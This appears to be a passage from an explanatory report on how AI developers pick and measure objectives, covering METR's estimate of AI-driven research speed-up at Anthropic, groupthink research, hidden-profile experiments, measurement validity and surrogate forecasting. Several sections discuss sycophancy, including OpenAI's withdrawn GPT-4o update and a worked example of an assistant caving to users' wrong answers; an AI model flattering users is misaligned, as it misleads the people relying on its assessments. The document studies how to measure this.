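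Terrace's reading of the ape studies led funders to withdraw from the field, according to Summerfield and colleagues. Their paper does not document an AI developer changing what it trained for because of such a reading, and neither do the exchange over Apple's puzzles or the METR and ARC Prize accounts. None of these sources shows that OpenAI trained its next model to do well in one harness and not the other, although that is easy to imagine.

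Anthropic's safety policy makes such a link explicit by tying precautions to a threshold, the point at which its AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely. In August 2026, Anthropic said it didn't believe it had reached that point, and it let METR examine its internal data for 11 weeks. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez reports METR's best guess that by October, progress was about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

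Whether Anthropic has reached the threshold depends partly on whether one counts all progress or only the part caused by AI. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8, just short of the threshold, while counting all progress puts the company at the threshold. Anthropic's statement was also two months older than METR's estimate, so they could both have been right when they were made. Anthropic has an incentive to read the threshold strictly, because crossing it brings burdensome obligations. METR's finding gains some credibility because, according to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected much acceleration. Terrace, too, had hoped for the opposite of what he found.

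### What advocates find

People who want a result to be wrong will put more work into checking it than people who don't care either way. A neutral analyst might have recorded Sol's 7.8% without investigating it. OpenAI had a reason to go through the game logs to find out why the score was so low, and it found a weakness that ARC Prize then largely acknowledged. The reply to Apple's paper likewise identified unsolvable puzzles that the original team had scored as failures.

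METR's time horizons have also improved the debate around them by attracting determined critics. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticises METR for taking its human comparison times from a small, unrepresentative group of people. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that models manage much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks. When the forum post *How to game the METR plot* questioned METR's data, a METR employee thanked its author for examining the data and showed that the upward trend did not depend on one disputed choice of curve.

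But advocates tend to look only for errors that hurt their own case. If the official harness had accidentally raised Sol's score, OpenAI would have had much less reason to investigate, and its advice to rely on tests that use its own settings might have been different. Open advocacy therefore works best when someone with the opposite interest can examine the same evidence. ARC Prize made this possible by publishing its gameplay logs and some of its games. Structured debates and adversarial collaborations, in which opponents design a test together, are meant to provide this kind of scrutiny.

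Challenging a reading of the evidence is much harder when one side controls that evidence. Anthropic redacted most of METR's reasoning about how much of the speed-up came from AI, including most of the evidence METR found most convincing. A critic who suspects that the 80% figure is too high or too low therefore has little evidence to test it against, and METR admits that readers have to rely on its judgement more than they should.

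## Group conformity and groupthink

Opposing advocates can check each other's evidence only if both speak. In the launch meeting, the product manager and the tester disagreed openly about the thumbs-up rate. If the tester had instead seen everyone else nodding, decided her doubts weren't worth an argument, and voted to launch, the minutes would have recorded a unanimous decision.

"Groupthink", the name many people would give to a committee's agreement on an objective, comes from a detailed theory that has done badly in most tests. Committees also agree because a manager wants them to, because each member follows the others, or because the evidence is good.

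### Janis's theory

The psychologist Irving Janis presented his theory of groupthink in a magazine article in 1971 and developed it in several books. He wanted to explain why experienced advisers had agreed to disastrous policies, such as the American-backed landing at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba and the escalation of the Vietnam War. He contrasted these with two successes, the Marshall Plan for rebuilding Europe and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis.

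Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, describes the theory as a chain of causes that starts with cohesion, the members' attachment to the group and to one another. Janis considered cohesion necessary for groupthink but not sufficient. Groupthink becomes more likely if the group is cut off from outsiders, the leader pushes a favoured option, nobody insists on methodical procedures, and the members have similar backgrounds and beliefs. Stress also raises the risk, especially when the group faces a serious threat and has little hope of finding a better plan than the leader's.

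In groupthink, members seek agreement at the expense of critical thinking. Janis listed eight symptoms. Members feel invulnerable, take the group's morality for granted, explain away warnings and stereotype their opponents. They also put pressure on dissenters, keep their own doubts quiet and believe that everyone agrees. Some become "mindguards", who shield the group from unwelcome information. The group then considers only a few options, ignores the risks of its first choice, makes little use of experts and has no plan for failure.

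A team rushing to launch before a rival, under an executive who has already announced the date, might meet many of Janis's conditions for groupthink. A routine choice of dataset would not, because Janis had extremely stressful decisions in mind. He also wanted to see practically all the symptoms before diagnosing groupthink, together with the conditions that produce them and the mistakes that follow, so one tester's silence would not be enough evidence.

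Some people use "groupthink" more loosely than Janis did, to mean any excessive wish for agreement, which psychologists had studied long before him. Others use it to mean whatever happened in a group before it made a bad decision. Aldag objects that this second use is circular, since every failure by a group would then count as groupthink.

### Case studies and experiments

*Twenty Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* lists some of the decisions that writers have attributed to groupthink, including Ford's launch of the Edsel and the marketing of the drug thalidomide. Starting from known disasters makes the theory easy to confirm, because someone who knows that a decision failed can usually find a warning that the group ignored. Successful groups may have ignored just as many warnings.

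*Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reviews some more careful studies. Tetlock and colleagues compared published accounts of ten political decisions with descriptions of ideal types, including groupthink and careful deliberation. The results matched Janis's classification of his own seven cases. But flaws in a group's structure and procedures predicted the wish for agreement, while cohesion and stress had little or no effect. In another study, the jury at the carmaker John DeLorean's drug-trafficking trial met most of Janis's conditions for groupthink but showed none of the symptoms. The researchers attributed this mainly to the jury's methodical procedures.

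Another study, which Janis co-wrote, examined 19 international crises and found that the more mistakes American leaders made in reaching a decision, the worse the outcome. This supports only the link between such mistakes and bad outcomes. It does not show that groupthink caused the mistakes, since leaders can neglect experts and alternatives for many reasons besides a wish for agreement.

Experiments have given especially weak support to the role of cohesion, which Janis considered the most important cause of groupthink. In an experiment by Leana, members of less cohesive groups kept more of their doubts to themselves, the opposite of what Janis predicted. Perhaps people find it easier to contradict colleagues they know well. A review of nine laboratory studies found no overall relationship between cohesion and the quality of decisions, although cohesion may lead to worse decisions in large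 groups held together by personal liking.

One defence of the theory is that these experiments did not create real cohesion. Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues (1992) therefore had members discuss what they had in common and wear group labels. They threatened some groups by saying a video of a poor performance would be shown in training classes. Cohesive groups under threat made poor decisions, as Janis would expect, but so did uncohesive groups under no threat. The cohesive groups again censored themselves less.

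The evidence on leaders fits the theory better. Groups with directive leaders proposed fewer solutions in experiments by Flowers and by Leana. In a third experiment, by Richardson, such groups mentioned fewer facts and showed more symptoms of groupthink. However, Moorhead and Montanari found that groups whose leaders promoted a solution considered more alternatives, although these groups also discouraged dissent.

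In 2000, Won-Woo Park tested 23 of the theory's predictions in a single experiment. According to Aldag, two results supported Janis and seven were statistically significant in the opposite direction. At the usual 5% threshold, chance would produce about one significant result in 23 tests, so the two supporting results are weak evidence, while the seven contrary results are harder to explain by chance. Park concluded that the predictions were "only partially correct", which Aldag thinks was far too generous.

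Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, found that researchers had adequately tested only a few of the groupthink model's 24 variables. Much of the theory is so far untested rather than refuted, but the full causal sequence it proposes, from group cohesion to bad decisions, has little support. Inferring from the theory that an AI team makes poor decisions because its members are close would therefore be rash.

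### Agreeing with the manager

Directive leaders might produce agreement without creating any wish for harmony. In Leana's experiment, groups with directive leaders tended to adopt the leader's solution, but their members privately agreed with it less. In two of the six historical cases that McCauley classed as groupthink, the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam, he thought advisers had complied without being convinced. In the other four, he thought they had come to believe in the decision.

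People may also conform before anyone tells them to. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff combing through research papers for unflattering implications. The former employee said that researchers who expected to be refused permission to publish would wonder why they should start a project at all. This is one anonymous account, but it describes how a company could narrow its research even if its researchers disagree with one another and with their managers.

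When all five members of a launch committee vote yes, some may only be obeying the manager. An anonymous vote before the meeting could reveal this, but it would be less useful for detecting groupthink, because members who have talked themselves out of their doubts will vote yes in private too.

When a group agrees on a launch, its members may have followed one another's choices, as in rational herding. Each would then sincerely favour the launch but have little independent evidence for it. If the members agree because of good evidence, they should be able to say what it is, and a strong contrary result should change their minds. A group affected by groupthink would be more likely to explain that result away.

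### Facts that only one member knows

A committee can also go wrong because its members know different things, even without any pressure to agree. Psychologists study this with "hidden profiles", tasks in which the facts that all members know favour the wrong option.

*Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* describes an example in which three judges choose between two candidates. All three judges know A's three weaknesses and B's three strengths. Each judge also knows two of A's six strengths and two of B's six weaknesses, which the other judges don't know.

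| Candidate | What each judge knows | What the three judges know together |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 strengths, 3 weaknesses | 6 strengths, 3 weaknesses |
| B | 3 strengths, 2 weaknesses | 3 strengths, 6 weaknesses |

Each judge prefers B, although A is clearly better. A vote would confirm the mistake, so the judges have to tell one another what they know.

Groups rarely reach the best decision when it depends on pooling information that different members hold. Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies of such "hidden profiles" from 25 years of research. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* summarises their result: groups with hidden profiles were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information. This ratio does not give the success rates. If 80% of fully informed groups succeeded, for example, the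 rate for hidden profiles would be 10% if the figure compares probabilities, or 33% if it compares odds.

Conflicting interests don't seem to be the main reason groups make poor decisions. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, researchers gave all members the same preferences and paid them for good decisions, and the groups still chose the inferior option most of the time.

Shared facts dominate discussions partly because more people can bring them up. Suppose each of three judges has a 20% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that only one judge knows comes up 20% of the time, while a fact that all three know comes up 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the time. This difference arises even if no judge is afraid to speak or prefers familiar facts.

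If the judges give every fact equal weight, each starts out favouring B by two facts. Their colleagues know eight facts that would count against B or for A. With a 20% chance of hearing each one, a judge learns 1.6 on average, not quite enough to change their mind. With a 30% chance, the average is 2.4, which is enough. Repeating the shared facts wastes time, but the judges choose wrongly because they hear too few new ones. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2011), in *Process gains in group decision making*, reach the same conclusion from their data, attributing the harm to groups pooling too little information, not to a bias towards shared facts.

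People may fail to reach the right answer even when they have all the relevant facts. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave each participant a share of the facts, then a written discussion that contained all of them. The participants were not in a group, so they faced no group pressure, yet they hardly ever solved the problem. The researchers attribute this to people judging new facts in light of the preference they have already formed.

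Launch committees in AI companies could easily face a hidden profile. Everyone might have the table of scores, while only a tester has noticed the model's flattery, only a support worker has read the complaints, and only a data engineer knows how many users gave up. OpenAI's release of the flattering GPT-4o is only a partial example, because the people who approved it knew that testers were uneasy. But they may still have needed someone to connect that unease with their colleagues' earlier discussions of sycophancy.

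A larger committee might not help. Groups of eight tend to talk longer than groups of three and spend more of that time on shared facts, but they don't necessarily make better decisions. However, the experiments exaggerate the problem, because researchers arrange the facts so that the shared ones mislead. In a real company, what the tester knows may usually agree with the scores, and stopping the discussion early would then do little harm.

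### What language researchers thought their colleagues believed

People can also misjudge how many of their colleagues share their doubts. In one form of this, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, each person who disagrees says nothing because they believe they are alone. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) looked for such mistakes in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that develops and studies language models. In May and June 2022, they asked respondents to say whether they agreed with each of a series of statements and to estimate what share of the field would agree.

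| Statement | Agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The field focuses too much on benchmark performance | 88% | 65% |
| The field focuses too much on scaling up models | 72% | 58% |
| Researchers should make more use of insights from related fields | 82% | 53% |
| Scaling up existing methods will be enough to solve practically any important problem | 17% | 47% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51% | 49% |

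The field appeared more enthusiastic about benchmarks and scaling than its members reported being. Misjudging the field's views in this way could affect what people work on. Michael and colleagues give the example of a young researcher who avoids an important topic because they expect reviewers to dismiss it.

Pluralistic ignorance is, however, a weak explanation for benchmarks. Respondents predicted on average that 65% of colleagues would share the complaint, so they generally expected to be in the majority. If they kept pursuing high scores anyway, a better explanation is that reviewers and employers rewarded such scores. Pluralistic ignorance fits work that draws on related fields better, since only 11% of respondents expected agreement there to be as high as it was. Even in that case, Michael and colleagues suggest that researchers may want such work but not know how to get results from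 it.

Some of the gaps may come from the survey's design. Respondents chose their prediction from five ranges, such as 40–60%, and the researchers averaged the midpoints. People with no idea might choose the middle range, which would pull the averages towards 50%. That could explain part of the large gap on scaling, where predictions varied widely, but it can't explain every gap. Half the respondents thought most research on explainable models was on the wrong track, while the average prediction was 36%.

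The 327 respondents were also only about 5% of the researchers who qualified. Americans were overrepresented, and people annoyed by benchmarks may have been more willing to take part. If so, the predictions could have been closer to the field's opinion than the answers.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. The survey ended months before ChatGPT appeared, and 73% of respondents worked in universities. Among industry researchers, 58% said private firms had too much influence, compared with 82% of academics.

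### A small community with shared funders

AI safety researchers form a smaller and closer community than NLP researchers, and Transformer argues that this has narrowed their thinking. Many of them live in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, where colleagues are often also friends or partners. Much of their funding comes from donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. One of these donors, Coefficient Giving, has provided more than $205 million for work on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also the main funder of Transformer, which discloses this. Training programmes such as MATS rely on the same few donors.

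Hiring can reinforce these ties. The independent researcher Alex Altair told Transformer that taking on somebody he already knows is much easier than vetting a stranger. Many researchers also publish on their own forums or as preprints, because academic review takes months and they believe they have little time. Outsiders then have fewer chances to criticise the work before others build on it.

Transformer's main example of a fashionable objective is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by working out what its internal parts do. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest "misguided" and attributes it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. NLP researchers complain that newcomers reinvent existing methods. In hidden-profile terms, the people who know about those methods are outside the group,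 so even a perfect discussion among its members would not bring that knowledge out.

The example does not clearly show groupthink. The researchers Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joke that students need advisers, funders need people to fund, and "There is free pizza." These ordinary incentives would attract people who privately doubted the work. The safety community also argues about its priorities in public, as the dispute over Wentworth's essay shows, and Google DeepMind has since pulled back from some of its interpretability research. Close ties also have advantages, since people who trust one another can share results quickly.

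Janis listed insulation and similar backgrounds among the conditions for groupthink, and McCauley's case studies found that they predicted it better than cohesion did. But few experiments have tested insulation, and Transformer does not compare the range of objectives in AI safety with that in another field. Researchers could study the effect of shared training by comparing applicants who narrowly won a place on a programme with those who narrowly missed one. If the two groups had proposed similar topics when they applied, but the trained group's topics had become much more alike three years later, the programme would be a likely cause. But its graduates might have converged because they learned which topics were promising, so the study would also need to track how useful their work turned out to be.

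### Public dissent and resignations

Nobody appears to have published a controlled study of groupthink inside a leading AI laboratory. Employees' public actions are weaker evidence, but some count against the idea that they all think alike. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a commentary by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, describes employees who opposed military contracts, asked a financial regulator to investigate their own company, and wrote open letters calling for better protection of whistleblowers. Few people can build the most advanced models, so companies have a strong incentive to keep them.

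Open dissent shows that some employees are willing to disagree, but it is much weaker evidence about the few people who approve a launch, who may all agree even when a thousand employees sign a letter objecting. Researchers had a similar argument about the Watergate cover-up, which Janis considered his best example of groupthink. When Raven found that President Nixon's group of twelve was not close-knit, Janis replied that a close-knit core of five made the real decisions. Anyone who accuses an AI company of groupthink should therefore specify in advance which group they mean.

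Employees who act together aren't always thinking independently. One of the commentary's examples of employee power is a threat to leave en masse, which got a chief executive reinstated after the board had dismissed him. Some of those employees may have thought the dismissal was a mistake, while others may have followed their colleagues or feared for their jobs and shares.

It is also unclear how often dissent changes what a company builds. The commentary argues that employees can influence which features get priority, how a new model is tested and which research gets resources, but accepts that executives control the budgets and that perhaps no single employee could stop a release. Some people have resigned after finding they had too little influence, and their replacements often had similar ideas.

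Resignations can make a laboratory's staff more alike in their views. Suppose that 300 of its 1,000 employees think it is pursuing the wrong objective. Each year, a fifth of these critics leave, along with about 3% of everyone else, and only a tenth of the people who replace them are critics. The share of critics falls from 30% to about 17% after three years and 12% after five, although nobody has changed their mind. This selection effect could be mistaken for growing conformity. Hiring "true believers", which the commentary says some laboratories are inclined to do, would speed up the decline in critics.

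When employees leave to found new companies, the industry may gain more competing objectives even as each company's staff becomes more alike. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, and some founders have said that they left to build AI according to different values. The industry gains this variety only if the new companies pursue different objectives once they need customers and investors.

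A laboratory could investigate why staff support for its objectives changes by asking the same anonymous questions every year and tracking each person's answers. If support rose only because critics left, the answers of those who stayed would barely change. If those who stayed became more supportive, they might have given in to their colleagues or learned something that persuaded them, so the laboratory would also need to ask for their reasons.

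## Remedies from the science of measurement

An anonymous staff survey is also a measure, and a badly designed one could record politeness as agreement. Social scientists have spent decades developing ways to check whether a survey or test measures what they think it does, and AI developers can borrow these methods. The methods can show a team that its numbers are misleading, but they help less if the team already knows, as CarCorp did when it settled for credit scores.

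### Defining a quality before scoring it

Jacobs and Wallach want developers to write down a measurement model, meaning the assumptions that connect a construct to things they can observe, and to test them before using the scores. Even measuring height requires assumptions, such as whether shoes count. Random errors with a ruler cancel out over many measurements, but systematic errors don't. On dating websites, men exaggerate their height more often than women and by more, so averaging a million profiles would still give the wrong difference between the sexes.

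Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, turn this idea into a procedure:

1. The team collects the various meanings that people attach to a word such as "sycophancy".
2. It narrows them to one explicit definition, which includes the behaviour that would reveal the quality. It also chooses indicators, the quantities that capture this behaviour, and a rule for combining them.
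3. It builds the instruments, such as instructions for raters and scoring software.
4. It applies the instruments to a sample of the system's outputs.

The team then checks every link between the word and the score before relying on the result, and may have to change the definition.

Developers often skip the second step. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotypes, went straight from a general definition to collecting material from crowdworkers. The workers had to decide for themselves whether, for example, a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype.

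A written definition also lets people object to a measure without reading code. Wallach and colleagues describe a measure for identifying text that demeans social groups, which counts patterns such as comparing a group to animals. People with disabilities might notice that the list of patterns leaves out calling them "inspirational", an omission an engineer could easily miss.

### A score for sycophancy

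Suppose the team with the helpful assistant wants to measure sycophancy. Some colleagues use the word for any excessive praise, others for giving in when a user is wrong. The team defines an assistant as sycophantic to the extent that it changes its assessment to suit what the user seems to want, when the user has given no reason to change it.

For its indicator, the team writes 1,000 factual questions, each in two versions. The user only asks the question in the first version, but in the second also confidently states a wrong answer without arguing for it. The assistant answers 800 questions correctly in the first version. In the second, it endorses the user's wrong answer on 120 of those 800, so its "caving rate" is 15%.

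Before interpreting that number, the team needs to know how much of it is noise. If it asks the plain questions again and the assistant now gets 24 of the 800 wrong, about 3% of answers change by chance. This checks reliability, which is whether a measure gives similar results when nothing has changed. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of an experienced New York teacher whose official effectiveness score was 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next.

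Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven kinds of validity. The team could test its caving rate for each of them.

| Kind of validity | What it concerns | A test of the caving rate |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Whether the measure looks plausible | Show users and experienced testers some answers that counted as caving, and ask if they agree |
| Content | Whether it covers the whole construct and nothing else | Ask the same people which sycophantic behaviour the questions leave out |
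| Convergent | Whether it agrees with sound measures of the same thing | Have trained raters judge flattery in ordinary conversations, and compare the rankings of several versions |
| Discriminant | Whether it picks up something different | Check that versions with high rates aren't simply less sure of their facts |
| Predictive | Whether it predicts related events outside the test | See if it predicts which versions draw complaints about bad plans the assistant had praised |
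| Hypothesis | Whether it supports what people already know about the construct | See if a version known to flatter, such as the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew, scores worse than its predecessor |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it | After the company starts rewarding low rates, check whether the assistant contradicts users who are right |

The caving rate would probably fail the content test. It covers only factual questions, so an assistant could score 0% and still praise every business plan it reads. The team could add a second indicator for undeserved praise, but would then have to decide how to combine the two. With a simple average, an assistant that never caves on facts but praises everything would look moderately sycophantic, even though it might badly mislead its users.

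When a check fails, the fault may lie in the definition or in the instrument. Wallach and colleagues suggest repeating the check with a second instrument built on the same definition. For example, if a language model marked the answers and the caving rate failed to predict complaints, the team could have people mark the same answers. If the people's scores did predict complaints, the fault was in the model's marking. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which examines language models as judges, distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. Marking every answer five times would reduce the random errors, but a judge biased towards agreeable answers would make the same mistake all five times.

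The team also has to choose which conversations to test. It can't replay old users' messages to a new version, because what a user types next depends on what the assistant just said. Developers increasingly simulate users instead, and then have to check that the simulated users behave like real ones.

Jacobs and Wallach acknowledge that all of this takes time, and Wallach and colleagues agree that getting the field to adopt their procedure would take a lot of work. The evidence for it consists mainly of failures that it might have prevented. For instance, a British benefits system could count two monthly wages as one month's income if a claimant was paid on 30 March and again on 29 April. Checking whether the result changed with the day the month began would have exposed the problem. But Jacobs and Wallach already knew about these failures. Neither paper compares teams that followed the procedure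 with teams that didn't, so it is unclear how many faults a team would find without that hindsight.

The procedure also can't settle which quality the company should care about. A recently bereaved user may want comfort more than a frank assessment of how they handled the funeral. If one version is more comforting and another more candid, good measures of both will show the size of the trade-off, but somebody still has to decide whether it is worth making.

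### Eight recommendations for benchmarks

A company that buys or downloads its tests relies on others to have done this work. Bean and colleagues drew eight recommendations for benchmark makers from their review of 445 papers. They illustrate the recommendations with GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics word problems.

1. **Define the quality.** The makers should state what they are leaving out and measure any component skills separately. GSM8K's makers noted that their problems require both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, but didn't separate the two.
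2. **Measure only that quality.** The problems also require arithmetic, so GSM8K's makers gave their model a calculator. Bean and colleagues would rather let every model answer with a formula that the scoring software works out.
3. **Choose representative tasks.** These should include variations that language models are known to find difficult, such as the same question in different words.
4. **Report the limits of reused data.** If a benchmark adapts an older one, its makers should explain the changes and compare scores on both.
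5. **Prepare for leaks into training data.** Makers should keep some questions secret. Models did significantly worse on new problems similar to GSM8K's, which suggests that they had seen the originals.
6. **Use statistics to compare models.** Makers should justify the number of questions and report the uncertainty in each score.
7. **Study the errors.** GSM8K's makers didn't, but other researchers later sorted models' mistakes into types and used the results to improve newer models.
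8. **Justify the claim.** Makers should explain why a high score is evidence of the quality they named.

Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of school mathematics, but that claims about "logical reasoning" need more support.

The sixth recommendation can be expensive to follow. With 800 usable questions, the difference between caving rates of 15% and 12% is smaller than the margin of error, which is about 3.3 percentage points if the two versions' errors are unrelated. Halving that margin would take four times as many questions. Some of the other recommendations could save money, since a small, carefully chosen set of tasks can be more valid than a large one.

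Bean and colleagues don't expect any benchmark to meet every recommendation. Multiple-choice questions, for example, are easier to mark than free answers but also easier to game. The researchers suggest that benchmark makers publish a completed checklist and explain each item they skipped, so that users can judge whether the benchmark suits their purpose.

Bean and colleagues based their recommendations on experts' reading of papers, and didn't test whether benchmarks that follow the recommendations predict models' real-world performance any better. A checklist is also fairly easy to satisfy without improving the test. If reviewers start to demand a section on validity, some authors will write a more persuasive section and leave the test unchanged.

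### Separating size, ability and error

One model may beat another on a reasoning test because it reasons better, or only because it is larger or handles the test's format better. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, Kearns (2025) uses the scores of many models on many tests to try to separate these explanations statistically.

Kearns combines factor analysis with scaling laws. Psychologists use factor analysis to look for a few underlying abilities that would explain why people who do well on one test also do well on certain others. It allows each test to have some error of its own, but usually doesn't account for a model's size. Computer scientists use scaling laws to predict a model's performance from its size. One version of these laws first reduces benchmark scores to a few numbers and treats those numbers as the model's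 capabilities. It doesn't account separately for errors in individual tests, so a quirk of one test's format can affect the estimate of a capability.

In Kearns's combined model, a score depends on capabilities, and capabilities depend partly on size:

score on a test = (weight₁ × capability₁) + (weight₂ × capability₂) + … + error for that test

capability = (effect of size × log of the number of parameters) + a part that size doesn't explain

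Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. Kearns first transforms the scores, because accuracy on a multiple-choice test starts at the level of guessing, climbs, and flattens near 100%.

Kearns fitted the combined model to the results of 4,395 publicly available language models on 19 sets of tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. Ordinary factor analysis found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation the tests shared and rose with model size. Some researchers have interpreted such a factor as general ability. The combined model found two large factors (41% and 36%) and a smaller one (14%). Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was mostly a proxy for model size.

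The thesis's results leave some doubt about this. Kearns also ran a version that transformed the scores but left out size, and it produced almost the same three factors (41%, 37% and 14%). The transformation therefore seems to have split up the dominant factor, with little help from the information about size. In the combined model, all three factors still rise with size. Adding size improved two standard scores that weigh a model's fit against its complexity, but made other measures of fit slightly worse.

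Kearns then tested whether the estimated capabilities could predict results on a set of tasks that the model hadn't seen. The combined model had a lower error than the scaling-law method on 12 of the 19 sets, and its average error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for the scaling-law method. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of the difference came from a single set of tasks. Both methods did much better than a prediction from size alone, which had an average error of 3.56.

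The approach is still useful for developers, because it makes them ask whether several benchmarks provide independent evidence. If a new version is larger than the old one and improves on ten tests, the team may have learned only that larger models score higher. But the method needs results from many models on a range of tests, and few qualities other than standard academic skills have been tested that widely. BIG-Bench Hard contains no tests of safety or of whether a model does what users intend. The analysis also doesn't show what the factors mean. Kearns had to infer that from the tasks associated with each one, so calling a factor "reasoning" raises the question of validity again.

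### Forecasting trust from approval

The team's hardest problem is that it may care whether users still trust the assistant in a year, but it has to decide about the launch this month. Economists face the same difficulty when they study job training or schooling. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to forecast a long-term effect from several short-term outcomes, called surrogates.

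The method needs two sets of data. One comes from past users and contains both their short-term behaviour and their later trust. The other comes from a trial of the new version and contains only short-term behaviour. The team uses the past data to work out how well each short-term outcome predicts trust, then applies those weights to the trial. In the simplest case,

forecast effect = sum of (effect of the update on each outcome × weight of that outcome).

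Suppose past data predict 0.5 units of trust for each unit of approval, and the update raises approval by 0.10. The predicted change in trust is 0.5 × 0.10 = +0.05, so the update looks beneficial.

This forecast is correct only if the update affects trust through approval alone. Suppose the update also gives users bad advice that they enjoy at the time, which directly lowers their later trust by 0.12. The true effect is then 0.05 − 0.12 = −0.07, and a team relying on the forecast would launch a harmful update.

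Using several surrogates can help because together they are more likely to capture every route to the outcome. The team might ask users a week later whether they regret following the assistant's advice. If past data show that each unit of regret lowers trust by 0.6, and the update raises regret by 0.20, the forecast falls by 0.12 to the correct −0.07. (This assumes that the weight on approval stays at 0.5 and that all the harm shows up as regret within a week.)

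The method requires two further assumptions. The first is that the trial compares similar groups of users, which random assignment ensures. The second is that the relation between the surrogates and trust is the same in the trial as in the past data. An AI company that trains on the surrogates is likely to break the second assumption, as Goodhart's law implies, because a click that results from flattery predicts less trust than one that results from help.

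Athey and colleagues point out that the two sets of data contain no evidence on whether the surrogates capture the whole effect. A team can test this only by waiting for the long-term results of some trials. They therefore suggest that researchers build a "library" of surrogates that have matched long-term results in several studies. An AI company using the method would have to follow some users of each version for months, even after deciding to launch.

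### How well the forecasts have matched long trials

Athey and colleagues tested their method on a job-training programme at several sites in California. They set aside Riverside's long-term results and forecast them using data from three other sites. With employment, earnings and welfare records from the first six quarters, the forecast came close to the programme's effect over nine years. Its standard error was 35% smaller than that of the direct estimate, because the method ignores later fluctuations unrelated to the programme. However, they found that six quarters were enough by comparing forecasts with the known result, so a team making its first forecast wouldn't know how long to wait.

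A broader test produced less encouraging results. *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) applied the method to nine trials of programmes in poorer countries, such as cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy, which had followed people for 5 to 20 years. The average true effect was 0.105 standard deviations. Forecasts from the paper's own version of the method, designed for this purpose, were too low by 0.050 on average, or about half the true effect. The forecasts' standard errors were about half those of the long trials, so the forecasts were more precise but less accurate on average.

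Adding surrogates helped only a little. With simple regression, the average shortfall was 0.059 using the single best surrogate and 0.049 using all of them. Bernard and colleagues think that the data still didn't cover some of the ways the programmes worked. They also took the "past data" from the control group of the same trial, which made the test easier in one respect. A company that has to rely on data from users of an older product might do worse.

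They suggest treating the forecast as a reasonable lower limit on the true effect. That may work for programmes designed to help people, if the routes missing from the data are also mostly beneficial. It would be dangerous in the assistant's case, because the missing route is harmful and the true effect (−0.07) is well below the forecast (+0.05).

Online companies have an advantage over development economists, since they can record hundreds of short-term outcomes. Lal, Imbens and Hull (2026), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies*, treat clicks, session lengths and so on as noisy signs of something hidden, such as a customer's satisfaction. Noise makes the forecast too small. In their simplest case, with *k* equally good proxies, the forecast captures this share of the true effect:

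k × V / (k × V + N),

where V is the variance of satisfaction and N is the variance of the noise in each proxy. If V and N are equal, one proxy captures half of the effect, four capture 80% and nine capture 90%.

This works because the errors in different proxies are unrelated and so cancel out. If flattery raises clicks, session lengths and return visits together, their errors are correlated, and adding more such proxies won't remove them. Lal and colleagues also assume that an update affects the long-term outcome only through the hidden satisfaction. They tested their method on simulated data and on the same Californian programme, so their results don't show how well it forecasts the effects of changing an AI assistant.

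Trust may not be the right outcome to forecast, either. Users can trust an assistant that regularly misleads them, and a company that chose trust because it had a year of survey data on it would again be choosing what is easy to measure, even if its statistics were better.

### Training on a validated score

Suppose the caving rate passes all seven tests, and the company then trains the assistant to lower it. The rate falls from 15% to 2%. But the questions included only users who were wrong, so the assistant has learned to disagree with anyone who sounds confident. It now rejects 30% of users' correct statements, up from 5%.

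If users who state a view are right 80% of the time, the assistant used to respond wrongly in 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 5% = 7% of these conversations. Its error rate has since fallen from 15% to 2% when the user is wrong, but risen from 5% to 30% when the user is right, so it now responds wrongly in 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 30%, or about 24%. The score was a good measure of the versions the team validated it on, but training produced a version unlike any of them.

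Jacobs and Wallach report a similar problem in American schools. When districts used test-based scores to decide which teachers to keep, some schools manipulated the scores and teachers were encouraged to "teach to the test". Bean and colleagues warn that benchmarks can degrade even if every developer acts in good faith, because developers keep whichever techniques raise the score, and those techniques gradually become specialised for the benchmark.

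Keeping some questions secret protects against memorised answers, but it wouldn't have helped here, because an assistant that contradicts everybody would score just as well on secret questions of the same kind. Adding questions in which the user is right would fix this fault, though training might then produce an assistant that exploits another gap in the test.

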